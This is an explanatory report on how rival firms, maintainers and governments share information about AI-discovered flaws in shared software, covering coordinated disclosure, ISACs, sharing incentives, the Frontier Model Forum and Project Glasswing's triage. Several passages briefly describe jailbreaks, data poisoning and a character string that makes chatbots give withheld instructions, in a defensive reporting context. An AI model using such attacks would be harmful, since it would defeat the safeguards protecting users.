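# How rival firms and governments share information when AI finds flaws in common infrastructure

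## Shared software flaws and the parties who must act on them

A vulnerability is a defect in software or hardware that an attacker could use to break its security. Competing companies often have the same vulnerabilities because they build on shared components, which are parts such as encryption libraries, operating systems, network protocols and chip designs that one group writes and thousands of others put into their products. When somebody finds a serious flaw in a shared component, the companies that use it have to repair their products at about the same time. To do that, they must pass secret information to one another, to volunteer programmers and sometimes to governments before attackers learn of the flaw.

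The usual practice is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells those who can fix the flaw, and publishes when a fix is ready or a deadline passes. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has acted as a go-between in such cases for decades. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* describes coordinated disclosure as a process in which participants keep asking what to do with the knowledge and who else needs it, until there is nothing left to do and nobody left to tell. AI has made that process harder because AI systems now find flaws faster than people can deal with them, and the companies that own the best systems compete with many of the firms they have to warn.

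### One flaw, from discovery to repair

A hypothetical flaw in an encryption library illustrates the chain of parties. An encryption library is ready-made code that programmers build into their own programs to scramble traffic between, say, a phone and a bank so that nobody in between can read it. The best-known one is OpenSSL. Most websites that use HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, rely on it, according to IT Pro's *Second-ever OpenSSL critical vulnerability teased, 10 years after Heartbleed*.

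When two computers open an encrypted connection, one sends the other a greeting. One field in the greeting begins with a number that gives the field's length. The invented library copies that many bytes into a 256-byte slot without checking that they fit. A sender who gives the length as 4,000 overwrites the memory beside the slot, and a skilled sender can choose the extra bytes so that the server runs them as instructions, without needing a password.

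The finder is a frontier lab, a company that develops the most capable AI models. Its model has searched the library's code overnight and found the missing check. To confirm the flaw, an engineer has the model write an exploit, which CERT/CC defines as software that uses a vulnerability to achieve some effect. This exploit only crashes a test server, but with more work it could take over the server, so the lab tells few people about it.

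The lab then reports the flaw to the library's maintainers, the programmers who look after it, who may well be volunteers. *Guidance for Security Researchers to Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures with Open Source Software*, from the open-source security foundation OpenSSF, recommends this route, in which maintainers evaluate the flaw, patch it and notify downstream users. "Upstream" refers to the project that writes a component, and "downstream" to the products and operators that use it.

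The maintainers run the exploit, see the crash and grade the flaw. Most of the industry uses CVSS, a severity score from 0 to 10 that combines factors such as how difficult the attack is and what access the attacker needs beforehand. A score of 9.0 or more counts as critical. OpenSSL's maintainers use their own four grades because, according to OpenSSL's *Security Policy*, CVSS does not properly reflect how broadly people use the library. Their objection is reasonable for shared components in general, since a flaw in a program with forty users can get the same score as one in a program with a billion. The invented flaw is critical on either scale, because anybody on the internet can reach it and ordinary installations are vulnerable.

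A flaw also needs a unique ID, which it gets from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public list of disclosed flaws. The American non-profit MITRE has run the list since 1999 (Rijo 2026, *CVE*). A vendor or security research organization with authority to assign IDs issues each one, so a bank in Lyon and a cloud company in Seattle can be sure they are talking about the same flaw.

The patch, the code change that fixes the flaw, is a single line that drops the connection if the length exceeds 256. Writing it takes ten minutes, but testing takes much longer because a critical flaw requires a new release of every version the maintainers still support.

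Most websites get the OpenSSL library from an operating-system distributor, a company or project that packages Linux with the other programs a server needs, rather than directly from OpenSSL. OpenSSL's maintainers therefore usually send distributors the details and patches of more serious flaws two weeks before a release, while the public learns only the date and severity, about a week ahead. Distributors build and test their own versions under an embargo, an agreed period of silence before the release. OpenSSL wants embargoes to last days or weeks, and its maintainers may stop notifying an organization that leaks.

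A cloud company, which rents out computing power, runs the library on the machines that receive its customers' traffic, in the ready-made systems it offers them, and in its own offices. It can patch the machines it controls within a day or two of getting the fix, but its customers have to restart the rest. The company is therefore both a vendor, which must produce or ship a fix, and a deployer, CERT/CC's word for a party that must install one.

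Device makers have a harder job. A company that copied the library into a router or an infusion pump four years ago, and has altered the code since, cannot use the upstream patch as it is. Its engineers must rewrite the patch for the old version, build new firmware (the software inside a device), test it, publish it and hope that buyers notice. Programming languages bundle encryption libraries too. In a mailing-list thread titled *OpenSSL Security Advisory*, one participant objected to a low-severity advisory issued without a new version number. The advisory concerned everyone who builds from the source code, including the distributors of Node.js and Python, and the participant expected security scanners to raise alarms that would take up "thousands of engineering hours". That is one person's estimate, but a small upstream decision can create work for people who had no part in it.

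Hospitals and banks at the end of the chain did not choose the library, can't write a patch, and may not know which of their machines contain it. They can also have little time to act. On November 8, 2026, the security firm VulnCheck published a batch of flaws in OpenEMR, open-source medical records software that an estimated 100,000 providers use. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that within 24 hours, attackers were using five of the flaws against decoy servers that VulnCheck had put online in seven countries.

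Governments have several roles in dealing with shared software flaws. They run hospitals and tax offices that need the patch, and they also warn others and set deadlines. In the United States, a directive from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) calls for patching in as little as three days where there are danger signs such as evidence of attacks (Garrity, 2026, *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026*). A government's intelligence services may also see a use for an unfixed flaw.

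### Why a published patch helps attackers

The patch for the invented flaw amounts to "reject lengths above 256". Anyone who compares the old code with the new can tell from the added line where the defect is and what input triggers it. This also works on commercial programs whose source code is secret, although comparing compiled programs takes more skill. Publishing the patch therefore makes every unpatched server easier to attack until somebody installs the fix.

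A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before the vendor knows of it, and an n-day is one that the vendor has already patched and disclosed. In *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, Woollacott (2026) reports figures from Google's threat researchers showing that attackers exploited an average of 10.5 flaws a month in 2025 and 18 a month from January to August 2026. About eight of these a month were zero-days in 2025, and 11 in 2026. That leaves two or three n-days a month in 2025 and seven in 2026, so more than half of the increase came from flaws that already had a public patch.

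Google's researchers think AI may be part of the reason, though they have not shown this. Attackers may find it easier to have AI tools compare patches and product versions than to look for new zero-days. Greig (2026), in *Google*, describes a case that fits this explanation. An AI research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's software, and one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, with five more doing so within seven.

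Most flaws are not exploited that quickly. Garrity found that among flaws with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026, the median gap between the CVE's publication and that evidence was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. About 23% showed signs of exploitation on or before the day of publication. The median covers all kinds of software, and attackers would probably exploit a critical flaw in an encryption library much sooner.

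The compromise between patching a flaw silently and announcing it before a fix exists is to get as many vendors ready as possible and have them all publish together. If vendors release a patch without saying what it is for, an operator has no reason to take a hospital system offline for it this week. Silence also doesn't protect anyone if someone else finds the flaw; as CERT/CC puts it, "If one person can find a vulnerability, somebody else can, too." Announcing the flaw before a fix exists is no better, because it gives attackers the advantage until one is released.

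When companies' products share a flaw, one company's patch date can put another's customers at risk. Suppose the distributor could ship its patch on Monday but the device maker needs until the end of the month. If the distributor ships on Monday, attackers can study the patch and use the flaw against the device maker's customers for the rest of the month. If it waits, its own customers stay exposed to anyone who has found the flaw independently. Neither company can pick a good date without knowing the other's, and there may be no date that suits both.

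### How many flaws, and how many attacks

By mid-November 2026 the bodies that number flaws had recorded more than 100,000 new ones since January, over twice the total for all of 2025. Loupia's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) takes this count from VulnCheck, which also says that researchers found most of these flaws with the help of AI. The monthly number of published flaws rose from 4,275 in January to 17,223 in November, according to *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a running tally by the research group Epoch AI. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) reported a June forecast for the full year, which the count passed before the end of September.

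AI does not explain all of the rise in published flaws. *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), from the Asia-Pacific internet registry APNIC, also points to organizations clearing old backlogs, more security notices on the code-hosting site GitHub, and the growth of software. The tallies also go by publication date, so some of the flaws in the 2026 figures were already known to someone in 2025.

Attackers use only a small part of what finders publish. Garrity counted 495 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the number of CVEs published in those months. The ratio was 2.7% in the second half of 2023. Flaws found with AI look no more dangerous than the rest. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 in Garrity's sample, or 1.3%. Garrity concludes that the effect of AI-assisted discovery so far has been "real but modest" and that people have overhyped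 it.

However, the ratio of exploited to published flaws fell even though exploitation increased, because published flaws rose by 45% over the previous six months and exploited ones by only 10%. Google's researchers, who count far fewer cases, recorded 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. Evidence of an attack can also surface months or years after the flaw does, as Garrity concedes, so the figure for 2026 may still rise.

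A low percentage is little relief to the people in the chain. Nobody knows beforehand which 1.4% it will be, so maintainers must check every report, and vendors must fix whatever turns out to be real. Help Net Security identifies human capacity as the constraint, because AI can find more flaws than analysts can verify, coordinate and patch.

### What turns a flaw into a crisis

Most software flaws can be fixed without coordination between rival firms or governments. If a company finds a mistake in a program that it writes and runs itself, it can fix the mistake on its own servers without anyone else having to act.

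Direct communication becomes harder to manage when many parties need the fix. If every vendor wants to speak directly to every other, five vendors need ten lines of communication and fifty need 1,225 (n(n−1)/2 for n parties). This is one reason to have a coordinator, a neutral party that passes reports between finders and vendors. OpenSSL's *Security Policy Update on prenotifications* (2020) describes another problem with having many parties, which a coordinator does not remove. A great many companies want advance notice because they ship the library or depend on it, but each additional recipient makes a leak more likely and slows notification.

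Knowledge of a flaw is more dangerous when no fix exists. Sometimes a one-line patch is enough, but a flaw in a protocol or a chip can take months of redesign, as happened with Spectre and Meltdown, the processor flaws that became public in January 2018. During those months, anyone who knows about the flaw could use it to attack those who don't.

The finder may also compete with the people it must tell. The lab in the example sells its services to the same businesses as the cloud company. It can protect its own servers on the first day, and it decides whether to tell the cloud company that day or on the thirtieth. If it waits, its sales staff could truthfully call its product safer in the meantime. The cloud company may not want to tell a rival which of its products contain the library or how many weeks it needs to repair them. The lab also has secrets to protect, since a stream of good reports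 lets competitors judge how capable its model is. Lawyers on both sides will want to know whether competitors are legally allowed to agree on a release date.

Firms have found flaws in shared software before, but AI makes this a regular occurrence. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview model could find vulnerabilities on its own, and gave selected partners access through Project Glasswing. OpenAI opened a similar program in May. Two labs using comparable models on the same public code may well find the same flaw in the same week without knowing about each other's discovery, and a criminal group with a good enough model could find it too.

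Rival firms, volunteer maintainers and governments need to share what they know about a flaw in a common component early enough for all of them to repair it, without informing attackers, giving the finder an unfair lead or breaking competition law. These aims conflict. Telling more people gets more products fixed but makes leaks more likely, and a company that waits for its slowest rival leaves its own customers exposed. Someone has to weigh these aims in each case, usually within days, and it is far from obvious who that should be.

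## Channels rivals set up before a crisis

When a lab's model finds a critical flaw, the lab has little time to work out whom to call at dozens of other companies, what those people may do with the information, and whether its own lawyers will allow the call. It helps if the companies settled these questions months earlier. In the United States they often do so through an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), where firms in one sector exchange security information even though many of them compete.

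ISACs go back to Presidential Decision Directive 63, which President Bill Clinton signed in May 1998. Private companies owned most of the country's power lines, banks and telephone networks, so the government saw little of what attackers did to them. Under the directive, officials were to encourage the owners to create a single center that would gather reports, analyze them, remove sensitive details and pass the results to industry and government. The owners could design it as they liked. Sectors set up separate centers instead, and financial firms opened theirs, FS-ISAC, in 1999.

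### From one bank's report to everyone's alert

When a bank applies to join FS-ISAC, the center's staff check that it is a financial firm. The bank agrees to rules on handling the information it receives, pays a fee based on its size, and names the employees who will have access. The checks matter because a criminal with access could read which banks were in trouble and why.

Suppose the bank's analysts later find an intruder running commands on a payment server and trace the break-in to the invented flaw described earlier, the unchecked length in an encryption library's greeting. Other banks could spot the same attacker from the internet addresses the attacker used and the digital fingerprint of a file left on the server, clues that security staff call indicators. The analysts enter these on the center's secure website with a short account of what happened, and choose whether to include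 the bank's name.

If the bank wants to stay anonymous, the center removes its name before other members see the report. Often that isn't enough, because a description like "a regional bank with an unusual payment system" may identify the sender to anyone in the business. The center then has to remove the region and the system too, and each deletion makes the report a little less useful.

The report also needs a label that tells readers how far they may pass it on. Most security teams use the Traffic Light Protocol, which FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains:

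| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the individuals who receive it, for instance the people on one call |
| Amber | The recipient's organization and its clients, where they need to know (a "strict" version leaves out the clients) |
| Green | The wider security community, but not the public |
| Clear | Anyone |

The labels have no legal force of their own. They work because members have agreed to respect them and a center can expel a member that doesn't. The bank in the example might choose amber, which would let other banks warn the clients who need to protect themselves, but not post the details online.

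The center's analysts then compare the report with others. If two more members have seen the same addresses, the bank is probably not the only target. The analysts grade the threat, write an alert and send it to the members as text and as a data feed that security tools can load. Members reply with their own sightings, and the analysts update the alert. If the label allows it, they also pass a version to other sectors' ISACs and to the government.

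Information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs) work best for attacks already under way. The members of FS-ISAC, the financial sector's center, are mostly firms that use software. They can block an address or switch off a feature, but they cannot repair an encryption library. If the library had no fix yet, describing the flaw to thousands of firms would be close to publishing it. Finders therefore normally report an unfixed flaw to the maintainers or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, and an ISAC becomes useful once its members can act on the problem.

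### Why members hold back

The bank in the example had little to gain from its report, because the attacker was already inside and the alert mostly helped other banks. Economists took up this problem soon after the first ISACs opened. In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003), Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn modeled firms that each decide how much to spend on security. When firms share what they learn, part of what one firm spends also protects the other.

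Some invented numbers show how the model works. Two banks, North and South, would each spend $10 million on security if they worked alone. Suppose half of each bank's spending also protects the other when they share information. Each can then have the same protection for about $6.7 million, since 6.7 plus half of 6.7 is about 10. If North stops sharing but South continues, South has to spend $10 million again, half of which still benefits North, so North needs to spend only $5 million. South has the same incentive to stop, and if both do, each is back to spending $10 million. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn conclude that without some incentive to share as agreed, firms will try to free-ride on one another's spending, and the gains from sharing will be lost.

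The temptation is easier to see in a single decision. Suppose that each quarter North and South both learn something the other doesn't know. Receiving the other's report saves a bank $5 million in damage. Sending one costs $2 million, made up of $0.5 million in staff time, $1 million for the risk that customers hear of the break-in and leave, and $0.5 million for the risk of lawsuits or trouble with regulators. The table gives each bank's gain in millions of dollars, North's first.

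| | South shares | South withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **North shares** | 3, 3 | −2, 5 |
| **North withholds** | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

If South shares, North gets 5 by withholding and 3 by sharing. If South withholds, North gets 0 by withholding and loses 2 by sharing. North is better off withholding either way, and so is South, so both withhold and get 0, when they could have had 3 each by sharing.

The result can change when the firms deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose North knows that South will stop sharing for good once North holds something back. Let *d*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight North gives to next quarter's money compared with this quarter's. Sharing every quarter is worth 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3/(1 − *d*), while withholding is worth 5 now and nothing afterwards. Sharing is at least as good when *d* is 0.4 or more, and any firm that expects to be in business next year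 should give future money at least that much weight.

The calculation assumes that South notices North's silence at once, but a bank that kept quiet looks the same as one with nothing to report. If South catches North only one time in ten, *d* has to be at least 0.87, and if South never finds out, no amount of patience is enough. The problem grows with the number of members, because thousands of firms will not shut down their exchange to punish one silent member, even if they know which one it is.

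A center can itself punish members that withhold by sending reports only to those that contribute. If North withholds while South shares, North now gets 0 instead of 5, so it does better to share and get 3. But if South withholds, North still does better to withhold too. The rule therefore makes sharing stable once it has started but gives neither side a reason to go first. It can also cut off a small credit union that has nothing to contribute and may need the alerts most, and a large bank can meet a quota with worthless reports.

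Anonymity and legal protection make reports cheaper to send. If anonymity removes the $1 million risk of losing customers, and a law removes the $0.5 million legal risk, a report costs only the staff time. When the other bank shares, a bank then gets $4.5 million by sharing and $5 million by withholding. It still gains more by withholding in a single round, but the patience needed for sharing to last falls from 0.4 to 0.1. However, anonymity also prevents members from seeing who never sends reports, so only the center's staff can keep track.

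The surest fix is for sending a report to benefit the sender directly. A bank that reports a strange file may hear from another member who saw it last month and knows how to remove it. If that help is worth $1 million and sending costs $0.5 million, sharing leaves the bank $0.5 million better off, whatever the other bank does. This may be why members are more willing to ask whether anyone has seen something than to write up an incident they have already dealt with.

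Sharing security information is worth more to firms whose products customers see as close substitutes, and to larger firms, according to *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005) by Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose. In their model, competing firms choose how much to invest in security, how much to share and what to charge. Sharing and security investment reinforce each other, whereas in the model by Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn firms that share cut their security spending. Both papers are theoretical, so it would take data to show which happens in practice. They don't conflict on the temptation to withhold, since an agreement to share can be worth a lot to its members and still tempt each of them to withhold information.

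Firms also worry about what regulators will do with a report. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry group, distinguishes voluntary sharing from incident reporting. Voluntary sharing is continuous and goes in every direction, while incident reporting follows a specific event and usually goes one way, from a company to an authority. The group warns against sharing channels that accidentally trigger reporting duties. A company that discusses a near miss with its peers and then finds that it owes a regulator a formal report will share less next time.

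### Whether firms use the channels

The most thorough public evidence concerns Automated Indicator Sharing, a US government system that began operating in 2016. The Department of Homeland Security set it up because the 2015 information-sharing Act, which also protects US firms that share cyber threat information, required the department to exchange threat indicators with companies by computer. Participants connect their systems to a government server, send the indicators they have seen and receive those from other participants.

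*CISA Faces Challenges Sharing Cyber Threat Information as Required by the Cybersecurity Act of 2015* (2024), an audit by the department's inspector general, found that the number of participants in the system fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, while the volume of indicators dropped by 93%. A large part of the lost volume came from a single federal agency that stopped contributing over security concerns, so the fall in participants is a better guide to companies' willingness to share than the 93%. The auditors said participation fell partly because CISA, which runs the system, had no plan for recruiting and keeping contributors.

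Going by the two banks, the system should have done well, since automation cuts staff time and the Act covers much of the legal risk. The weak point may have been the information participants received. In an earlier audit, in 2022, the inspector general found that most indicators lacked the context needed to act on them. An internet address can be almost useless without details of who used it, when or for what, and making reports easier to send won't save the exchange if they don't help the receiver.

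Sector channels have done better in some emergencies. From September 2012, attackers flooded the websites of large American banks with junk traffic for months. FS-ISAC raised its alert level within days, and banks used it to trade the addresses of the attacking machines. This fits the model well. Customers could already see that the websites were down, so a bank lost no reputation by reporting an attack, and the next target needed the addresses quickly. The case is weaker evidence about whether firms share secrets that would embarrass them, and no study of that kind of sharing matches the scale of the inspector general's audits.

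The Multi-State ISAC, an older channel that serves state and local governments, lost its federal funding in September 2025 and moved to paid membership. Many of the local governments it serves have fewer than five full-time security staff, according to SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026). The non-profit that runs the center is now testing whether OpenAI's models can help these governments find flaws and decide what to fix first. Because they will always receive more information than they give, a strict reciprocity rule would cut off the governments that need help most.

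The Department of Homeland Security also dissolved a council in which companies and officials had discussed threats under legal protection since 2006. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that a 2026 replacement lacks that protection. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's security chief, said industry leaders had relied on the protection to speak candidly about vulnerabilities. The 2015 Act expires on December 11, 2026, under a stopgap extension. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, reports that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it through 2035. A firm deciding now whether to join a channel cannot know how much legal protection it will have in January.

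Firms are still forming information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs). Security Boulevard (2026) reported in May that the major US telecom providers had formed their own.

### What the frontier labs have agreed to share

Frontier labs were not yet a sector when the ISACs began. Their nearest equivalent to an ISAC is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later, and in March 2025 all six signed a voluntary agreement to share certain information about the risks of advanced AI.

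The Frontier Model Forum gives examples of the three kinds of information the agreement covers. The first is flaws in AI models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) and data poisoning (planting harmful material in the data a model learns from). The second is threats to the models, including the identity and methods of people trying to break into them. The third is "capabilities of concern", meaning signs that a model could help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, or act on its own in dangerous ways.

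Recipients may use what they learn only for listed purposes, such as testing their models, improving safeguards and repairing their own systems. If OpenAI tells Google about a jailbreak, Google's safety team can block it in Gemini, but its sales team may not use it in a pitch to OpenAI's customers. This rule addresses one deterrent to sharing, the fear that a competitor will use a report against the sender. The Forum also says it built legal and technical systems to protect trade secrets and keep the exchange within antitrust law.

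A flaw in an encryption library doesn't fit neatly into any of the three categories. If a lab's model found the invented flaw, the lab could tell the other five, under the heading of capabilities, that models can now find such flaws. But the agreement covers flaws in AI models, not in libraries like OpenSSL, so the labs would have to exchange the details some other way. One way is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, whose partners share what they learn. Anthropic chose the partners, though, and Madhavi Singh points out in the competition-policy publication ProMarket that Google was among the more than 40 companies at the launch while OpenAI, Meta and Oracle were not.

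The Forum's membership is also narrow. It does not include SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, or any startup or smaller firm, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. The Chinese companies that make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are not members either. In February 2026, the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* announced plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier labs. In May, the Forum described the expansion as still in progress. A small membership has advantages, because six firms can notice who never contributes, and each loses a lot if the others stop trusting it. However, it also means that information about a jailbreak that works on most models reaches only some of their makers.

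The members have used the channel to exchange collections of jailbreaks, reports of security flaws and safety procedures. The Frontier Model Forum says this has led to concrete improvements at member firms, but it gives no figures. No outside auditor has reviewed the Forum's sharing as the inspector general reviewed Automated Indicator Sharing, so it is hard to tell whether the six members share most of what matters or only what they lose little by sharing.

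The channel also covers distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. US labs accuse Chinese competitors of doing this to their models on a large scale without permission. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect such attempts. The case for sharing is strong because a copier can spread its questions over hundreds of accounts at several labs, so each lab sees only a fragment. Labs could compare account details, network addresses, patterns of behavior and "hashed" prompts, which are scrambled fingerprints that let labs check whether they received the same question without revealing it.

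Yet the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, told Congress that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing detection, and had not discussed countermeasures at all, because of antitrust concerns. Just Security, which quotes the testimony, adds that in-house lawyers often stop researchers from directly contacting their counterparts at other labs. Legal uncertainty limits what the companies share even though they face a common opponent and would all benefit from sharing.

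### The planned ISAC for AI

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House announced a wider channel, an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) that would pass information about AI security threats between all the critical infrastructure sectors. It assigned the center's creation to Homeland Security, the National Cyber Director's office and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Cybersecurity Dive noted that existing ISACs each serve an industry, and that this would be the first for a technology.

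The plan for an AI information-sharing center moved slowly. On February 3, 2026, Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, said a draft memo was circulating among the agencies, officials had several options, and there was no launch date. He wanted to get it right so that companies would not feel they needed to build "a separate, parallel group" later. Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) gave the plan's status as an "ongoing policy dialogue".

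By early December 2026 there was still no sign that the AI-ISAC had opened. In September, the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) reviewed the new federal, state and private options for sharing flaws that AI finds, and it did not include the AI-ISAC. The government had meanwhile built a separate clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, which receives and checks reports of software flaws found with AI. CISA's role is also uncertain. Geller (2026) found in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that public discussions of the president's new AI task force had left the agency out, and experts told him this could make it harder for the group to work with companies that run critical infrastructure.

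A private association based at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida announced its own AI-ISAC in October 2025, according to EIN Presswire's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025). This center is separate from the one in the federal plan, so a company told to "report it to the AI-ISAC" could easily contact the wrong one.

People disagree on whether the federal center is worth having. In *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, IT-ISAC, the technology industry's own center, argued for using the existing centers. Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, likewise told a House subcommittee in June that building on relationships people already trust would be quicker and more effective than starting new institutions. He also asked for channels that favor "signal rather than volume", a sensible lesson from Automated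 Indicator Sharing. Singh sees more use for a new center, because one under government supervision would give companies less reason to form private alliances that choose their own members.

Meserole makes a good point about trust, and a body that spends its first two years recruiting will not help with the flaws of 2026. But under the existing system, a lab that wants to warn every sector about an attack its model has made easier would have to deal with a separate center (ISAC) for banks, hospitals, telecoms, power companies and so on, most of which it doesn't belong to. A small office that took one report from a lab and passed it to all the ISACs would solve most of this problem without asking thousands of firms to join anything new.

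In January 2025, CISA published a voluntary playbook for the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its partnership with private companies (CISA, 2025). The playbook explains how partners can share information about incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems, which legal protections apply and what the agency will do with a report.

### Getting one report to several AI developers

AI models are also becoming shared components, and the same weakness can appear in several of them. A researcher might find a string of odd characters that makes chatbots from three companies give instructions they are supposed to withhold. The person who has to tell the companies is often an outsider who doesn't belong to the Forum and may not know where to report the problem.

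*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI, run by developers, security organizations and public databases. Three of the 12 accepted anonymous reports. The shortest form, one of OpenAI's, had 7 fields, and the longest, MITRE's, had 53. To identify the model, most forms asked only for its name, although developers told the researchers they also need to know the version and whether the person used a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Many AI researchers did not know the forms existed.

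The researchers found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, even when the competitors' models probably have the same flaw. They suspect competitive motives, which would fit the payoff table. Someone who finds a flaw therefore has to fill in a different form for each company, and if they stop after one, the other companies may never hear of it.

FLARE-AI is an open-source system for reporting flaws. Researchers designed it with advice from 49 people at 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC. A reporter first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it with bad intent, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the answer to the last question is yes, the form stops and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because possessing the evidence can be a crime. The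 other answers determine which questions come next. Six fields are required, and a reporter can fill in up to 30.

The system then turns the answers into a standard file that people and software can read. The reporter can download the file and send it personally, in which case FLARE-AI keeps no copy. Otherwise, the reporter chooses from a list of dozens of developers, coordinators, security agencies and databases, and the system sends the report to all the chosen recipients at once. If the report names a model, the software adds that model's developer and the relevant coordinators to the list.

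In the chatbot example, this means none of the three companies has to decide whether to warn a rival, because the researcher has already warned everyone. This avoids the temptation in the payoff table for flaws that outsiders find. When a lab discovers a flaw in its own model and suspects that others have it too, warning them still depends on the Forum or a private call.

Sending a report to more places also makes a leak more likely. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract thieves, which is one reason FLARE-AI does not store reports. They also acknowledge that people could abuse the mass delivery of reports. Small developers may struggle to connect their systems to FLARE-AI. Researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had already found, and their complaints led to changes in the form. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured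 whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs, and a developer that receives a report does not have to act on it.

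## Checking and sorting what an AI system finds

Developers and maintainers are more likely to act on a report if the sender has checked it first. An AI system's raw output is a long list of suspected flaws, some wrong, repeated or harmless. Before a lab reports flaws to a rival, someone has to reproduce them, remove duplicates, rate how dangerous each one is, work out which products contain it, draft a fix and decide which reports to send first. Anthropic's Project Glasswing has a detailed public record of this work, including the parts that have gone badly.

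### Who belongs to Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, to give selected organizations access to its model Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work. It kept the model from the public because it judged that the model could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws. *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners: the cloud providers Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the technology companies NVIDIA, Cisco, Broadcom and Apple, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

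Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $125 per million tokens of output. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organizations. Partners have to share information and good practice only "to the extent they're able", so each company decides what it can pass on. Several of them compete directly in cloud computing or security software, and a stricter duty might have kept some of them out. Anthropic itself made a firmer promise, to report publicly within 90 days.

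According to *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026), Anthropic expanded the project beyond its first 50 or so partners in June. In October it moved the members into a larger program with three levels of access, for which security teams can apply.

Partners mostly scan their own code. Anthropic's May 22 update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and its team thought the false-alarm rate was better than that of human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser. Outsiders cannot check most of these results, because partners can fix their own products without telling anyone.

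Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself, more than 1,000 of them by May, and publishes running totals. The table compares the first totals, preserved in Openwall (2026) and the May update, with those on Anthropic's dashboard as updated in November (Anthropic, 2026).

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
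| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

### Reproducing the flaw

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produces, before anyone has checked it. Anthropic pays six outside security firms to check candidates. The firms reproduce the problem, decide whether it is a real bug, rate it and write the report for the maintainer.

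For the hypothetical flaw in the encryption library, an engineer would install the version that the model scanned, send it a greeting with a false length and see whether the server crashes. A crash alone doesn't prove that an attacker can reach the fault, because the model may have called a function inside the library directly, with a value that the rest of the program never passes to it. The engineer therefore has to trace a path from something an outsider controls, here the greeting, to the line that fails.

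The engineer also has to consult the project's threat model, the list of attacks the software is supposed to withstand. For example, if a program assumes that only its owner can edit its settings file, its maintainers won't count a crash caused by a malicious settings file as a vulnerability. The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* describes giving the AI model each project's threat model before the scan, and reports few false positives. The Foundation had received $1.5 million in donations from Anthropic, but the method makes sense regardless, because it removes a class of useless reports before a person sees them.

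By November the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009 as real, a rate of 94.2%. That is a good result, but the firms had reviewed only 17% of the candidates, and the sample wasn't random because Anthropic puts those that look most serious first. The confirmed total also includes bugs that had already been reported or that maintainers don't intend to fix.

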